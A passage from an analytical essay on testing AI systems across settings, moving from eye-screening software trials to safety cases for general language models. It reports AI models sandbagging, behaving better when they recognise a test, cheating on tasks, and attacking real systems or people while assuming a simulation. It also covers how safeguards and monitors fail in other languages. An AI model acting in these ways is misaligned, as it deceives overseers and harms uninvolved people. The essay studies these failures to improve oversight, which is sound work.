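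False alarms complicate this argument. Suppose the district's eye clinic can see 600 referred patients a year. With a specificity of 95%, the software raises 480 false alarms. If half of those people attend, along with the 180 who have the disease, the clinic has 420 people to see, which is within its capacity. With a specificity of 70%, there are 2,880 false alarms, and at the same attendance rate 1,620 people need the 600 appointments. If the clinic can't tell who is most urgent, only about 67 of the 180 people with the disease get one. If those 600 appointments previously went to people who came because their sight was failing, the new service could be worse than no screening.

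Specificity is much quicker to measure than sensitivity because most people tested don't have the disease. By the same formula, measuring a specificity of 70% to within five percentage points requires 323 people without the disease. A clinic that photographs 50 people a day could find them in seven working days, provided a specialist grades every photograph.

The harm caused by delay is therefore a good reason to keep the pilot short, but not to skip testing. The programme can check false alarms and rejected photographs in the first few weeks, then estimate sensitivity as cases accumulate. A full silent trial may be impossible, since there is no existing service to run it alongside. Until the programme knows how many cases the software misses, staff should tell people with a clear result to come back if their sight gets worse.

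Random allocation is another way to learn without making everyone wait. The Tanzanian trial is designed to give half of its participants the software at once. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that Tanzania's health ministry, which collaborated on the trial, has committed to using AI in eye screening in several regions.

### Who should pay and who should publish

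Three charities funded the Tanzanian trial, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. A ministry can't rely on charities every time a company releases a product or an update. The developer earns money from the sale, so it should normally pay for the local test, including clinic staff time. But the developer should not choose the sites, analyse the results or decide whether to release them. A ministry, or a body shared by several countries, could charge each developer a fee and commission the test itself. For a free app with no income, such as the cassava app in Tanzania, a public agency or donor would have to pay.

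The body that commissions the test should publish the results, whatever they are. Van Calster and colleagues question whether journals should require an external validation with each new model, because the requirement may encourage researchers to report one favourable setting and leave out the rest. A public register of planned tests would make missing results easier to notice.

The published report should give the software version, the threshold, the equipment, the number of rejected inputs, and the counts of cases found and missed at each site. Makers of cameras and X-ray machines should announce software changes too, since Mackenzie and colleagues show that many versions can be in use at once. A clinic using the same camera in a neighbouring country could then start from a tested threshold and spend its limited budget testing the system on the patients and conditions that the earlier study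 left out.

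## What this implies for safety cases for general models

A ministry that has tested eye-screening software in its own clinics can write down why it believes the software is safe to use there, in a document engineers call a safety case. A British defence standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". That wording comes from ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for its own projects. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers should keep them up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

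The health ministry's main claim might be that this version of the software will leave patients in 40 named clinics better off than they would be without screening. The ministry would break that into smaller claims, for example that the software catches about 90% of severe cases and that anyone without a readable photograph sees a specialist. The evidence would be a local test with 139 confirmed cases and the specialists' appointment records. If the clinics buy new cameras, the ministry can see which parts of the case it must recheck.

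A general language model has no specified application or environment. On the same day, it may advise a clinical officer in Nairobi, write code for a bank in Toronto and chat with a teenager in Lima. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope in which the case holds. The scope is probably the hardest of these to write for a general model.

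The kind of harm a safety case addresses also matters. Wrong advice about malaria mostly hurts the person who asked for it, but most work on AI safety cases concerns catastrophes, such as an attack that kills thousands of people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a rationale that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below some limit, such as 0.1%.

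### Four arguments that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort safety case arguments into four types and illustrate them with a diamond that a robber might steal. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security company says it is safe (deference).

| Argument | Claim about the model | Main evidence | Does it hold in a new country or language? |
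|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It can't cause the harm, even without restrictions | Tests that draw out its best performance | Mostly, if the tests did that |
| Control | Restrictions would stop it | Attempts to get past filters and monitors | Only where the restrictions work as well |
| Trustworthiness | It wouldn't cause the harm even if it could | Good behaviour in many kinds of test | Only if use resembles the tests |
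| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | The adviser's record | Only for questions on which people have checked the adviser |

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), works through an inability argument about cyber-attacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, designs harmless tasks that require the same skills, and decides under what conditions to run them. If the model fails at the tasks, the developer argues that it would also fail at a real attack.

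Published documents now partly follow this pattern. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also includes a review of the argument by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which is a small step towards deference. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took a narrower scope in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessing only the agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a four-week period.

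These documents limit their scope by date, model or who is using the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to extend a conclusion to future models within a specified scope. The headings of Anthropic's eight claims mention no country or language. That is reasonable for harm from models working inside one company, but a safety case for a chatbot with users everywhere needs to address both.

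In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to check safety cases. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, describing the scope better will improve a safety case only a little.

### Missing abilities

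Of the four arguments, inability is the most likely to hold everywhere. The tuberculosis software missed more cases in Tanzania because the patients there were different, but a model that doesn't know how to design a pathogen still won't know how when the user is in another country.

That is only true if the test drew out the model's best performance. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks with an ordinary prompt, and 60% after engineers train it on worked examples. The 20% reflects one team's prompts, and a more skilful user in any country might get much better results. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to train the model on demonstrations of a task before concluding that the model can't do it. They also want a margin of safety, which developers can show by testing the model on easier versions of the task. If it fails at those too, slightly better tools are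 unlikely to make it dangerous.

One objection is that ability depends partly on the target and the user. A model that can't break into a well-defended bank might still break into a hospital whose server has missed three years of security updates. Whether a model gives "no significant help" to a novice also depends on what the novice already knows and whom they can ask. A developer can answer much of this objection by testing the model against the weakest realistic target and with skilled users.

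It is harder to find tests that are difficult enough. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It needed other evidence to judge that the model was unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A model could also hide its abilities. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's findings by the law firm CMS, reported in January that some models could underperform strategically when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet of their doing so spontaneously.

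Inability claims also hold only for a limited time. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that both inability and control arguments will eventually fail, because both assume that a model's abilities stay below some level. A developer may therefore be able to use one inability test for every country, but that test would not cover next year's model.

### Safeguards in other places

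Claims about safeguards are closer to claims about the eye clinics in Thailand, because both depend on the conditions in which the model is used. The model has to refuse harmful requests in the user's language, and the monitor that checks for failures has to work in that language too. If the monitor raises an alarm, someone has to be able to read the conversation and know whom to call.

Small drops in the performance of each safeguard compound. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in English and a monitor catches 90% of the rest, so 0.5% get through (5% × 10%). In another language, the model refuses 85% and the monitor catches 70% of the rest, so 4.5% get through (15% × 30%). Neither safeguard is much worse, but nine times as many requests get through. This calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. Clymer and colleagues warn that one jailbreak might defeat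 both at once, in which case the figures would be higher.

Safeguards for a model that a company hosts itself may well transfer better than most of the medical and credit systems did. Thai nurses worked in 11 clinics with different rooms and internet connections, whereas a company can run one model and one monitor on its own servers and correct a fault for every user on the same day. It can also have the monitor read an English translation. The government institutes that tested refusals in ten languages found only modest average losses outside English.

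Central control doesn't guarantee that anyone notices a fault, though. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the report, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content. If a company can overlook such a long gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, it could easily overlook a weakness in a language that few of its staff read. Central control doesn't extend to models whose weights are public, because anyone can run those without the monitor.

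For deliberate misuse, too, an average across languages is the wrong measure, and a safety case should report the result for the worst language tested. Poor tuberculosis screening in Tanzania harms Tanzanians and the people they infect, but a model that doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests in Swahili can harm people anywhere. A criminal in London can translate a request into Swahili and translate the answer back.

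### What a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find none in which the model helped with a serious crime. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n conversations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and for large n it comes to:

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

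For 3,000 clean conversations the bound is 0.1%. The same arithmetic lies behind the drug regulators' guideline on side effects.

The bound covers only the population that the reviewers sampled. If 1% of all conversations are in Swahili, about 30 of the 3,000 will be, and 30 clean conversations are consistent with a Swahili failure rate of almost 10%. If the reviewers sampled only American users, they have no bound for Swahili. The formula also doesn't apply to prompts that testers invent, unless real users write similar prompts about as often.

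Evidence from public use has the same limit. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That use is a very large sample, but it is weak evidence about any language or task that was rare in it.

Random testing also can't rule out a catastrophe. If a model will have a billion conversations, keeping the total chance of a catastrophe below 0.1% means a chance of about one in a trillion per conversation. To show that, reviewers would need three trillion test conversations without a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues therefore look to redundancy, where a catastrophe would require several systems to fail together. But the developer then has to show that a new language or a new group of users wouldn't make them do so.

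Averages can hide a large difference even when the sample is enormous. Suppose 98% of conversations are in languages where the model fails 0.1% of the time, and 2% are in languages where it fails 2% of the time:

average failure rate = 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 2% = 0.138%

A developer that allows an overall failure rate of up to 0.2% would pass its own test, even though one group of users faces 20 times the failure rate of the other. In a million conversations, there would be 980 failures in the larger group and 400 in the smaller one, so 2% of the conversations would produce 29% of the failures.

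Reviewers can find the gap with little work if they look for it in the second group. If they read 150 conversations from that group, they would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they sampled from all conversations instead, they would have to read about 7,500 to get 150 from that group.

### Models that recognise a test

The gaps between test and use described so far come from the people and places in the sample. Language models add another source, because some behave differently when they recognise a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that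 let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Noticing a test does no harm if the model then acts as it would have anyway. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

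In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt opened by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test announced to the model could understate cheating about fivefold.

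Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, during AISI's cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted a software supply chain attack on people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

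Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. This is a kind of relation shift, because signs that usually indicate a harmless exercise were present when the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

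### METR's review of Anthropic's report

In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

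The last point is the most damaging, because an alignment test that both a well-behaved model and a misaligned one that hides it well would pass gives no more warning than the unchanged AUC did for the imaginary anaemia app. If risk is low mainly because models have limited abilities, that reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator in Nairobi or Bangkok with only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

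METR had more access in its later work, but outsiders faced the same difficulty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A regulator in another country can rely on METR's judgement but can't check whether the redacted evidence applies to how the models are used there.

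### Where the comparison with countries breaks down

Testing a general model before deployment is a little like validating X-ray software in one country before using it in another. More X-rays from Tanzania would eventually show how the software performs there, because an X-ray looks the same whether or not anyone is studying it. But if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

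Some of the medical methods still help. Developers can replay real conversations, as in a silent trial, so that the inputs contain no signs of an artificial test. This works less well for agents, because sending emails or moving money has real effects, and a simulated mailbox may contain signs of a test. Evaluators then have to examine the model's internal workings or monitor it closely in real use, and neither method is yet reliable enough to be conclusive.

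Countries are also easier to list than the situations in which a model might infer that no one is monitoring it, which nobody can list in full. A health ministry, for example, can name every district where it plans to use a product.

### What a case could state

One way to tie a general model's safety case to a specific application and environment is to have the developer and the deploying organisation each write part of it. The developer covers the model, including what it can't do and how the central safeguards work, and the hospital or bank covers its own use. For Penda's clinics in Nairobi, OpenAI could have supplied evidence about GPT-4o, but only Penda could have described its guidelines, the tests it has available and how its officers respond to alerts. When people use a chatbot directly, no deploying organisation is involved, so the developer would have to write both parts.

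The table shows how a developer might set out the scope of the claim that at most 0.5% of conversations give usable help with a serious crime. All the figures are invented.

| Setting | Evidence | Upper bound | Status | Review when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat in English | 6,000 random conversations, no failures | 0.05% | Covered | The model or monitor changes |
| Chat in Swahili | 600 random conversations, no failures | 0.5% | Covered | The model or monitor changes, or Swahili use doubles |
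| Chat in Telugu | 150 random conversations, no failures | 2% | Provisional | Reviewers reach 600 conversations |
| Chat in Ewe | None | None | Untested | Anyone plans a service in Ewe |
| Agents that make payments | Simulated tasks in English | None for real use | Untested | A supervised pilot ends |

One failure among the 600 Swahili conversations would raise the bound to about 0.8%, and Swahili would lose its status. The developer should also review a setting if local speakers and the automated monitor begin to disagree more often. Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors continuously check whether a safety case still holds, and withdraw approval if it doesn't. They also recommend a "risk case", in which somebody argues that the system is dangerous. People who know the local language and institutions would be well placed to write one, though some would need help running the tests, as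 Kenya's institute apparently did.

Testing by language is practical on a modest scale. In June 2026 UK AISI released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It covers five languages, in both text and speech.

### A model that people use everywhere

A developer could fairly object that such a table is unworkable for a worldwide product. With 100 languages, 20 kinds of use and five kinds of user, there are 10,000 settings. Reading 3,000 conversations in each means reading 30 million conversations, which would take 2.5 million hours at five minutes apiece. The developer would have replaced the model long before the reviewers finished. It also often doesn't know what its users are doing or where they live.

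This rules out testing every combination, but the developer doesn't have to. One well-designed inability test can cover every row of the table. For safeguards, the developer can group settings that are similar in the ways that affect the result, then test the largest groups and those where it expects trouble. If the monitor works equally well in three closely related languages, a small sample may be enough for the fourth. The developer can list the rest in the table as untested, which takes almost no effort.

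Publishing a list of untested languages might help criminals choose one to exploit, but they can already try several in an afternoon. Keeping the list secret therefore probably does more to keep buyers uninformed than to prevent misuse. A developer that is still worried could give the list to regulators first and publish it only after fixing the worst gaps.

The severity of the possible harm is a better guide to which untested uses to allow than a single rule for all of them. Blocking every untested use would deny Ewe speakers a service that might help them, only because few developers have bothered to test their language. But developers would have little incentive to test anything if every untested use were allowed. A developer could let people ask everyday questions in Ewe, with a clear warning that nobody has checked the answers, but withhold the payment agent until Ewe speakers have tried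 it under supervision.
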